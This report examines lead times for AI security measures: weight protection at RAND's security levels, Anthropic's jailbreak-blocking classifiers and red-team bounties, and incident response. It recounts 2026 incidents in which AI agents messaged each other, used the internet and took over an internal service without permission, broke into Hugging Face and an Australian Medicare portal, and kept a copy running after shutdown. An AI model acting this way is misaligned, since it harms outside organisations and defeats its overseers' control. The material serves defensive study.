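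Anthropic's ASL-3 covers fewer threats than RAND's SL3, which includes insiders. Two-party approval makes theft harder for an employee acting alone, but Anthropic did not set out to stop two employees working together or one helped by a foreign state.

Anthropic left out the strongest states on the grounds that testing should confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons laboratories does not need a model's advice on pathogens. This reasoning is reasonable for a threshold about helping people with basic scientific training. However, a state that stole the weights could pass them on or lose them to someone else, and the reasoning no longer holds once a model can help states too.

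### Buildings, chips, suppliers and people

Work on the top level takes years, mainly because much of it is outside the developer's control. The SL5 Task Force focused the first revision of its standard, in 2026, on this slow work: building facilities, buying hardware and developing capabilities within the organisation. A developer cannot do these things at short notice. The group began in March 2025 and, according to SL5 Task Force's *About*, leads about a hundred technical participants, including security engineers from AI companies and government specialists. It aims for frontier AI infrastructure to be able to reach security against the strongest states by 2028 or 2029.

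The building comes first because every other protection at this level relies on physical security. A section of the standard called *ICD 705* is named after the US government's rules for rooms where staff handle its most closely held intelligence, and the standard adopts part of those rules. A site that only has to prevent theft of weights and encryption keys needs fewer of the rules than one that must also prevent sabotage or contain an AI system acting on its own. The developer therefore has to decide which threats to guard against before architects can finish the design, and construction has to finish before anyone installs sensitive computers.

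*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP) by Nevo, who also led the RAND study, sets out a similar order. The US government would begin with a feasibility study, including whether it could convert existing buildings. It would then build small pilot sites that can run models but not carry out large pre-training runs. Full-scale centres, costing tens of billions of dollars, would follow once the pilots had worked. In an emergency, the pilots would also house a model found after training to need this protection, which would shorten the unprotected period even if the large centres were late.

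Protecting model weights requires suitable chips as well as a secure building. Developers encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights during use by keeping them in an area of the hardware that even the people who run the machine cannot access. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

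Current products fall short of SL5. According to the standard's section on *Security architecture*, the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor, and manufacturers do not design against attackers with physical access to the equipment. A research design published in 2024 removes the dependence on the separate processor, but it is still far from a product that companies can buy in bulk. The section on *Open questions* includes whether suitable chips will be available in time.

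The same section raises the question of whether long-distance connections between secure centres can resist the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row. Nobody knows the answer, and a developer would need it before choosing its sites. If the connections can't, staff would have to carry large quantities of data between centres on physical storage, which might rule out training one model across several places. A company that had already built three medium-sized centres would then have needed one large one instead.

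The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that few companies sell the key hardware, so buyers have little bargaining power over its security. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows hardware and software only from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source. Thiergart thinks the US doesn't have time to move the supply chain home, which leaves the harder task of designing controls that still work when some component may be compromised.

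Staff need vetting before they can work in the finished building. Thiergart considers the US government's security clearances too slow for AI companies, many of whose key researchers are not American citizens. She also doubts that these companies can copy the strict division of information used in secret programmes without ruining their productivity, or persuade their best engineers to move to a data centre in the desert. The companies therefore need a new, faster kind of vetting. Nevo thinks this may require changes in the law, for which the nuclear industry offers a precedent.

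### Separating the slow work from the switch

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the SL5 Task Force's mission is to give American laboratories the option of operating at SL5, so that they can "activate SL5 within 3-6 months of choosing to do so". It does not ask them to operate at SL5 now. The slow work has to go ahead whatever the latest tests show, but a company can leave the faster work until it has a reason to do it. The faster work includes moving the weights into the isolated site, cutting the site's outside connections and changing how researchers work.

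If the slow work takes thirty months and the switch takes six, a company that has done nothing has a lead time of thirty-six months, while one that has finished the slow work has a lead time of six. If the trigger gives six months' warning, the first company would be unprotected for thirty months and the second would have no gap. About six months passed between OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity and its first Critical one. Claude Opus 4 came 87 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that much warning, a three-month switch would finish a few days late and a six-month switch about three months late.

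The division suits companies because the activities that most hamper researchers fall into the second group. A company can have the building and go on working freely elsewhere until the danger justifies moving in. But it has to believe in the danger enough to pay for the building years in advance.

No one has shown that a frontier company can switch to SL5 protection in six months. The company would have to move its most valuable work into an environment where it had never operated, while its competitors carried on as before. Thiergart did not know whether a company could still serve customers from a model under SL5 protection. If it couldn't, activating SL5 would mean withdrawing the product, and the decision might take much longer than the move. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by running a smaller model at a pilot site for a few months and publishing how long the move took.

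The task force thinks that companies on their current path will probably not reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research. In her talk, Thiergart said that the infrastructure work had to happen within one to two years and that the effort was probably about three years late.

### How far the laboratories had got

In February 2024 the former Anthropic employee guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few might be doing some SL4 work, and that some were much further behind.

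If both were right, the typical laboratory moved up by less than one level in more than a year. Neither estimate rests on published evidence, and the two speakers could easily have meant different things by "between SL2 and SL3". Both also wanted companies to spend much more on security, so they may have leaned towards low figures. Still, the estimates agree with the new standard that Anthropic published in the same month as Thiergart's talk. It covered most SL3 attackers but not the insiders with the best access.

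Later evidence is less direct. Anthropic stopped promising roughly SL4 security in February 2026, which suggests it did not expect to reach that level soon on its own. After the RAND study, Nevo wrote that even if US security suddenly depended on protecting the country's AI systems from hostile states, doing so would still take years.

An outsider would also find it hard to check a company's security level, because the standards are unfinished. FAI found that the most common security standards were not written for AI training. For example, they rely on inspecting traffic as it crosses the edge of a network, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between chips inside the network, at volumes that ordinary monitoring may not be able to handle. They also don't cover checkpoints well enough, although each one is a portable copy of the model. Companies therefore have to treat their clusters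 like ordinary data centres or improvise their own rules.

Several bodies were working to fill the gap in 2026. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3, on SL5 (by Thiergart) and on a framework from CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards (NIST, 2026). NIST has also drafted a publication on AI data centres, which *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, from the law firm Wiley, describes as voluntary and meant as groundwork for later guidelines. A builder can start without a finished standard, but may have to rebuild whatever the final version doesn't accept.

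The list of things to protect is also growing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same method to the research ideas that improve models and finds 44 attack routes. A limit on outbound data can't stop a researcher from passing on an idea in a short conversation.

### Whether AI can shorten the build

The strongest reason to doubt these long lead times is that AI systems have become very good at security work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic was strengthening its safeguards and calling for legislation along the same lines. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, he wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this was typical of what AI was finding across the industry.

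Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more research into similar environments. It was also writing replacements for outside suppliers' software, with Claude's help, and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks to make time for all this.

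Eighteen thousand repairs would have taken a human team far longer. Replacing outside software is perhaps the better sign of progress, because Nevo had proposed leaving the methods for such rewriting to DARPA, the US military's research agency, and a private company had begun to do it with a commercial model. However, the number of repairs is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and new software has its own flaws until people or machines have tested it thoroughly.

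Progress is much slower where a fix depends on somebody else. Anthropic's (2026) vulnerability dashboard shows that by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the flaws, about 12 percent, had been repaired. Some reports were recent, and maintainers may have repaired flaws without telling Anthropic. The low figure is still consistent with Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, a May 2026 article on the same search that described patching as the bottleneck.

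Construction and chips depend on others much more than software work does. Suppose the software work takes twelve months and the secure site takes thirty-six, and the two proceed in parallel. If AI cuts the software work to three months, the whole build still takes thirty-six. If the site could not begin until the software work was done, the total would fall from forty-eight months to thirty-nine. Faster software work shortens the build substantially only for security levels that need no new buildings or chips, which probably means SL3 and much of SL4.

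AI might speed up parts of the physical work too. It can help to design a chip, check the design mathematically or draw up plans for a site. It is much less help with delays such as waiting for a planning permit, for a factory that has sold its output for the next two years, or for a background check in which an official has to interview a researcher's former neighbours. Governments could shorten some of these waits. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a given level of security. Converting an existing secure site would probably save more time than any of these measures, if the feasibility study that Nevo proposes finds a suitable one.

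Anthropic's restricted clusters show that a company can isolate its most sensitive work without waiting for a new building. The clusters make theft harder, but Anthropic has not claimed that they would stop a state's top-priority operation. They are best seen as a partial measure that reduces the danger while slower security work continues, if that work is under way.

Attackers have the same tools. RAND's scores describe what each class of attacker could do in 2024, and RAND warned that the scores might change substantially. If open models reach Astra's abilities during 2027, as Haigh expects, a criminal gang might find as many unknown flaws as RAND associated with states. The measures RAND listed for SL3 would then no longer stop the attackers SL3 is supposed to stop, and a company that had spent two years reaching SL3 would have to start on the next level to keep the same protection.

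## Building classifiers that block misuse

A misuse classifier is a separate AI model that reads what users ask and what the main model answers, and blocks a defined class of harmful content. The developer builds it from its own smaller models and trains it mostly on text its models have written, without needing a new site or chips that are not yet on sale. The lead time therefore depends on research, testing and repair, which a company largely controls.

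Anthropic has described in detail how it built such classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports tests of a prototype. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) then explains how the company adapted the method to guard Claude Opus 4.

### From a threat model to a trained classifier

The work starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with the main model and how. After consulting Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, Anthropic concluded that someone with only basic scientific training would need help with dozens of separate questions over weeks or months. The help would also have to be reliable and detailed, because such a person often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. A trick that works on a single question would therefore help this attacker very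 little, so Anthropic aimed its classifiers at universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a system's protections for most questions in a domain.

That decision makes the classifier's task much easier, and it is the most debatable step in the build. If a novice could get a complete plan in one afternoon and carry it out alone, a jailbreak that worked for a day would be enough. Anthropic considers this scenario less likely and claims less protection against it.

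The team then writes rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, to sort requests into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and those that could be legitimate but relate to the threat. In the paper's example for chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping to scale up production of a restricted chemical. Sharma and colleagues stress that the permitted categories are essential, because without them the classifier refuses too many harmless requests.

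A language model trained without refusals, called a helpful-only model, then writes questions that cover every category in the rules, and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier trains on the same content in many forms. Contractors supply ordinary questions and answers as examples of what the classifier should allow.

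Finally the developer fine-tunes existing language models on these examples, which means training them further for this one job. Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to check the user's request and another to read the answer while the main model writes it. After each token t, the output classifier estimates the probability p_t that the whole answer will turn out harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Nobody can take back text that a user has already seen, so the number that matters is the highest estimate so far. Training on that maximum alone is unstable, because only one token in each answer then teaches the classifier anything. The team therefore trained on a mixture:

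p = (1 − ω) × p_t + ω × max(p_1, …, p_t)

The weight ω starts at 0, where every token counts, and rises to 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

### Testing a prototype against paid attackers

Developers test classifiers by red-teaming, or getting people to attack them. Anthropic ran its test with HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from an unguarded model.

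The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000 for the programme. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no participant answered more than six questions across all their reports.

However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That is too much for a commercial product, so the result shows only that a very strict classifier can stop universal jailbreaks. The test also uncovered a fault in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because of this fault, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Developers therefore have to red-team the deployed system as well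 as the classifier.

To connect these scores with real danger, Sharma and colleagues modeled weapon-making as a series of steps. They assumed an attacker as good as their best participant, with a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and only partial information otherwise. If partial information were useless, the attacker would get useful help with every step about 0.6 percent of the time for a ten-step process and about 0.004 percent for a twenty-step one. Real steps aren't independent, though, and an attacker might fill a gap from a textbook or by asking again. The researchers present their model as an illustration, not an estimate.

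### Making the classifier cheap enough to use

Very few users want a weapon, so a classifier with even a small error rate blocks mostly innocent people. If one request in a million were dangerous and a classifier wrongly refused 0.38 percent of the rest, it would refuse 3,800 innocent requests for each dangerous one.

Sharma and colleagues reached the 0.38 percent figure with a later version that covered only chemical weapons. They had written many more rules about harmless content, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller underlying model. There were about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 percent. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the main model.

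When tested on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, the model guarded by classifiers refused more than 95 percent, while the same model with only its refusal training refused 14 percent. When the team applied the improved method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, refusals rose to about 1.74 percent of traffic.

Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that they averaged 50. A grader told them whether each answer passed, but a real attacker would have to judge that alone.

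Anthropic argues that jailbreaks also make the answers worse. In the challenge, answers that passed averaged 4.8 points for detail, compared with 7.0 for answers from an unguarded model. Anthropic concedes that much of this difference probably arose because participants moved on once an answer passed. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unguarded ones. The challenge is good evidence that breaking the system takes days of skilled work, but weaker evidence that successful jailbreaks yield poor information.

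Within a year Anthropic had greatly reduced the computation its classifiers needed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. They also ran a lightweight check on all traffic and sent only suspicious conversations to a more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version the lightweight check is a linear probe, which multiplies the main model's internal values by learned weights, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. The main model has already computed those values, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

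| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here is that one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The drop in cost is the best-supported result. If the original system still added about 24 percent to the cost of running a model, the new one would add less than 1 percent.

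The gain in strength is harder to establish because the testers found so few weaknesses. If the original and final systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the final one would come up about 15 percent of the time. Under the same assumption for the version with two ordinary classifiers and the final system, it would come up about half the time. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than in the paper's headline comparison of 0.38 percent with 0.05 percent. The paper's table shows that the original design refused 0.073 percent of live traffic, and that both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

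Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But a bounty may not attract the best attackers. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two ordinary classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

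Anthropic ran the final system as a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 to measure refusals on real requests. The system scored live traffic without affecting customers. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier. A trial like this requires customers, so a company with no product in use would have to guess how often its classifier interferes with legitimate work.

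### Anthropic's calendar

Anthropic's documents date most of the steps between its first policy and the successor system.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic outlines the ASL-3 standard in its first scaling policy |
| 2024 | It runs an earlier bounty programme, probably the test of the prototype |
| January 2025 | Sharma and colleagues publish the method |
| Early 2025 | Anthropic holds the public challenge on chemical weapons |
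| 24 February 2025 | It releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet without the classifiers, then decides to have them ready for its next top model |
| Before 22 May 2025 | A new bounty tests the production classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 22 May 2025 | The classifiers go live on Claude Opus 4, for biological weapons only |
| December 2025 | The successor runs as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| January 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues publish the successor |

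If the research began with the first policy, producing a published method took about sixteen months. Fitting that method to a product then took less than three months, counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another company could now skip part of the research, although Sharma and colleagues left out some details for security reasons. Anthropic also began the product work with trained staff, working software and a pool of experienced attackers. A company without these would probably need more than three months.

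A developer can take most of the steps before it has a dangerous model. The threat model and the rules depend on knowledge of weapons, which specialists already have. The developer can tune refusals on traffic from its current products. It can also red-team the classifiers on an older model, as Anthropic did when it put its production classifiers in front of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not need them. Cunningham and colleagues compared systems that guarded different Claude models because they judged that a system's resistance depends mainly on the classifier and much less on the model behind it.

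The synthetic examples are a partial exception, because a helpful-only model can write only the harmful answers it is capable of producing. Examples from an older model may therefore miss things that the new one has learned. The developer can write the first set early and add to it once the new model exists.

Some of the work has to wait until the model is finished. The linear probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed, but a probe reads one model's internal values, so the developer has to train a new one for each model. This is probably quick, because the examples carry over and Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of them. A company that wants protection from the first day could start with an ordinary classifier, which takes more compute, and add the probe later.

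The final checks need a near-final version of the model too. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic used known jailbreak techniques to create about 10,000 variations of 25 harmful biology questions, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of them. It also replayed attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty. The new classifiers blocked 98.3 percent of these, compared with 93.1 percent for the older system that had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming. Programs can run tests like these without waiting for human attackers, so the tests add little to the lead time.

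### Repair after release

Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, so a classifier needs updating for as long as it is in use. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how much a defender can learn from very few examples. They took one successful example of each of six known kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each example, and trained a classifier on the imitations.

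The best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions the defence had not seen by a factor of more than 15. The models dated from 2024 or earlier. The experiment also assumed that the defender had already noticed the attack, but if an attacker keeps a jailbreak private, the defender has no example to imitate.

Anthropic tried the same approach on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming, training on the earlier half and testing on the later half. The share of successful attacks in the later half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. However, false alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. If every update did this, the classifier would become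 steadily less useful to biologists unless the developer kept adding harmless examples to the training data.

Anthropic expects simple repairs to take between one and ten days, and weeks to months if an attack exposes a flaw in the design. It predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would exist on one day in every five to ten, or less. That could mean as many as 73 days a year. The share of time during which such a jailbreak works is

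R / (F + R),

where R is the time to repair one and F is the time from that repair until the next one becomes public. If repairs take three days, Anthropic's estimate requires that a new jailbreak become public no more than once every 15 to 30 days.

The unprotected period for misuse therefore consists of short gaps that continue after the safeguard is finished. These gaps matter less if an attacker needs weeks of steady help, because that help is repeatedly interrupted. If one good session is enough, a patient attacker could still cause the harm by waiting for one of the few unprotected days each month.

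### How long an expert needs to break through

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how full-time experts tested systems from the leading companies and found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. On a leading system from 2024 or 2025, they took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for biological misuse. On another released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new method. That is about forty times as long, but the two systems may have come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly any one company improved.

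The institute's experts needed far fewer hours than participants in Anthropic's bounties, partly because the goals differed. Anthropic required detailed answers to a fixed set of questions. The institute measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, and warns that this does not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. It expects a novice to need far longer than its own staff. Seven hours is still a small obstacle for an organised group that can hire an expert.

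Progress has also been uneven. In the December talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about fifteen times easier to break than closed ones, since anyone who holds the weights can switch off a separate classifier.

Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. Companies get stronger safeguards by working on them, so a developer gains very little by delaying that work until its models are more capable.

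### From biology to cyberattack

A finished classifier shortens work on the next one more when the two dangers are similar. Sharma and colleagues moved from a broad set of weapons to chemical weapons alone by writing a new constitution and reusing the training process. In May 2025 Anthropic was considering extending its live classifiers from biological weapons to other kinds, and the successor system used rules for all four kinds. The software, staff and repair methods carry over between these fields. The threat model, rules and harmless examples need fresh work, but the same kinds of specialist can do it. None of these papers gives the time a new field took, so the saving is plausible but unmeasured.

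Cyberattacks are harder to block than biological misuse because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A security engineer looking for a flaw to repair may send exactly the request a criminal would. In biology, fewer legitimate requests resemble dangerous ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system at OpenAI whose first stage uses little compute and checks only whether a conversation is about biology. A similar check for software would flag much of what programmers use these models for.

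Anthropic could tolerate short gaps in its weapons classifiers because a novice needs weeks of advice to build a weapon. A model that carries out a cyberattack itself may need only hours, and the fastest takeover of AISI's hardest simulated network took a little over five hours. A jailbreak that works for one day would leave enough time for such an attack, so a repair time that is acceptable for biological weapons could be much too slow for cyberattacks.

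In 2026, OpenAI responded partly by checking who its users were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* lists three levels of access. The default model has standard safeguards. Verified defenders get more precise safeguards that allow work such as examining malicious software. A more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is for specialised authorised jobs such as trying to break into a client's network, and its users face stronger checks. This avoids some of the ambiguity, but verifying customers has its own lead time. A criminal who steals a verified defender's account also gets that defender's access.

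The default safeguards were weaker than OpenAI wanted. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. AISI's experts had needed seven hours for biology, which suggests that cyber safeguards had roughly caught up with the better biological ones of 2025, though the tests differed too much to support a stronger conclusion.

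In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described what the company called its most robust safeguards yet. They included classifiers that read the model's internal activations, much like Anthropic's probes, and systems that look for dangerous patterns across several conversations. OpenAI also ran an automatic search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about a month on a thousand of them. Using more chips can shorten such a search, which may save some of the time that human red-teaming takes.

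OpenAI reported that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The figure doesn't measure how much harmful activity still got through, and a classifier can block more simply because its threshold for blocking is lower. OpenAI acknowledged that honest users would notice the difference, and let them retry blocked requests on a less capable model. This is a sensible compromise for ordinary programming, but it helps less when a defender needs the stronger model to find a difficult flaw.

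OpenAI released these safeguards 154 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cyber. It spent that time rebuilding even though it already had biological classifiers. Its earlier High models did have their own protections. Twenty-nine days after releasing the safeguards, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Anthropic's existing classifiers would have saved it little of this work, since it had built them in 2025 only for weapons of mass destruction. It could reuse the training process, but someone would still need to decide which requests to refuse.

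## Building incident response and threat intelligence

Some attacks get past every classifier, and in 2026 several break-ins came from AI companies' own models during internal work, where filters on customers' requests didn't apply. Incident response is the work of noticing such a failure, finding the cause, stopping the damage and warning the victims. Security teams do this faster when they have threat intelligence, which is knowledge of the likely attackers, their goals and their usual methods.

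A company can buy much of its incident response and threat intelligence capacity within weeks. The rest has a modest cost but takes longer to build because it depends on practice, trust and legal agreements.

### What the capacity consists of

Investigators need logs, the records of what users, machines and models did. Storage is cheap and a company can switch on logging in days, but a ninety-day history takes ninety days to accumulate. Logs of customers' conversations also raise legal difficulties. In May 2025 Anthropic described a system that searches past conversations for harmful use. It performs better than the live classifiers because it has more time and computing power, but privacy and data retention limits restrict what it can search. Companies face fewer restrictions on logs of their own tests.

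Detection rules define which patterns in the logs should raise an alert. Security vendors sell ready-made rules for ordinary break-ins. Rules for spotting an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions are newer. Staff have to tune them on real activity, because people soon ignore a rule that raises hundreds of false alarms a day.

Incident response also needs someone on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so this takes at least 4.2 full-time staff, or five or six once holidays and training are counted. Outside firms can fill gaps quickly. For example, CrowdStrike, a security company, worked on OpenAI's July incident from the early days of the response (OpenAI, 2026). Analysts who can recognise a hacking group by its habits are harder to find, because they learn by following such groups for years.

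A consultant can take a few weeks to draft a procedure that sets out who does what during an incident. The procedure won't work unless the person on duty at night has the authority to shut down an expensive experiment and trusts managers to back the decision if the alarm is false. Granting that authority is easy, but people get used to using it only through practice.

The company also needs contacts at other companies and in government. An official may not act on a warning from a stranger, and a company's lawyers may not let staff share evidence about customers without an agreement.

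### How long four incidents took

Response time has four parts: detection (noticing that something is wrong), attribution (establishing who or what is responsible), containment (stopping it), and notification (telling the victims or the public).

Four incidents between autumn 2025 and summer 2026 give some idea of these times. In the first, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude for espionage against about thirty targets. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations while being tested. The table counts days from the first intrusion, except where it gives another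 starting point.

| Incident and responder | Detection | Attribution | Containment | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July attack, Hugging Face | 2 | 9, with OpenAI's help | 2 | 5 (public) |
| July attack, OpenAI | 8 | 9 | 9 to start, 18 to finish | 9 (victim), 10 (public) |
| Medicare portal, OpenAI | 55 or fewer | 55 or fewer | No lasting access found | 84 (agency) |
| Espionage, Anthropic | Start date not public | By November 2025 | About 10 after detection | Targets about 10 after detection, public about two months |
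| Anthropic's tests | Not public | Not public | Not public | At least three months (public) |

### The July attack on Hugging Face

The agents broke in on Saturday 11 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), they took their last action on the Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access. Several monitoring systems picked up signs of the attack while it was running, but nobody connected the signs or raised their priority. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, reported that the company had improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". This suggests that the company had lacked weekend cover.

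Hugging Face used AI to sort its alerts and then to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, and now advises others to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident. Strict misuse classifiers therefore give every defender slightly more to prepare. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access through its programme for verified defenders, but a company that waits until an attack to apply will get access too late.

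Hugging Face could not work out whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert pointed to unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and on 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The two companies compared evidence and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI began containment that day, and by 23 July it had shut down the known workloads of the model family mainly responsible. It then found one more copy running and stopped it on 29 July.

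OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, also describes earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents passing messages to one another and accessing the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A second alert on 5 July led responders to discover that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline the same day, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

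OpenAI could detect odd activity and repair a damaged system within two days. But it had no rule that strange behaviour by a model was reason enough to stop and call in senior people, so it got no benefit from the fourteen days between the June alert and the attack. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The security advisory firm IANS also concludes in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that OpenAI missed warning signs. Such signs look clearer in hindsight, but an unauthorised takeover of an internal service is hard to mistake for routine activity.

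Outsiders have checked this part of the incident less thoroughly than the attack itself. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes all three early warnings and the entire response.

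### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the portal on 18 June and retrieved some files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time. OpenAI discovered the access when it reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 55 days after the access. If OpenAI had kept its records for only thirty days, it might never have found out.

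OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. That was 84 days after the agent got in, by the dates the prime minister gave, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

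In July OpenAI had told Hugging Face within a day of the alert. By then Hugging Face had announced an attack and its security staff were in touch with OpenAI, which made the warning easy to deliver. In the Medicare case no one was expecting a warning. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, but the government learned of the breach only from that message.

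The government was also slow to respond. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and read the email nearly 36 hours after it arrived. After a weekend, on 15 September, the agency confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The prime minister's office heard about the flaw nine days after the email arrived.

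Repairs were under way by 14 September, 87 days after the agent got in. The agent had left nothing behind, but until then anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as saying that flaws are now exploited about 10 hours after they are detected, compared with about two and a half years in the past. If he is even roughly right, checking an inbox once a day is too slow. The agency's monitoring also missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

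### Anthropic's two cases

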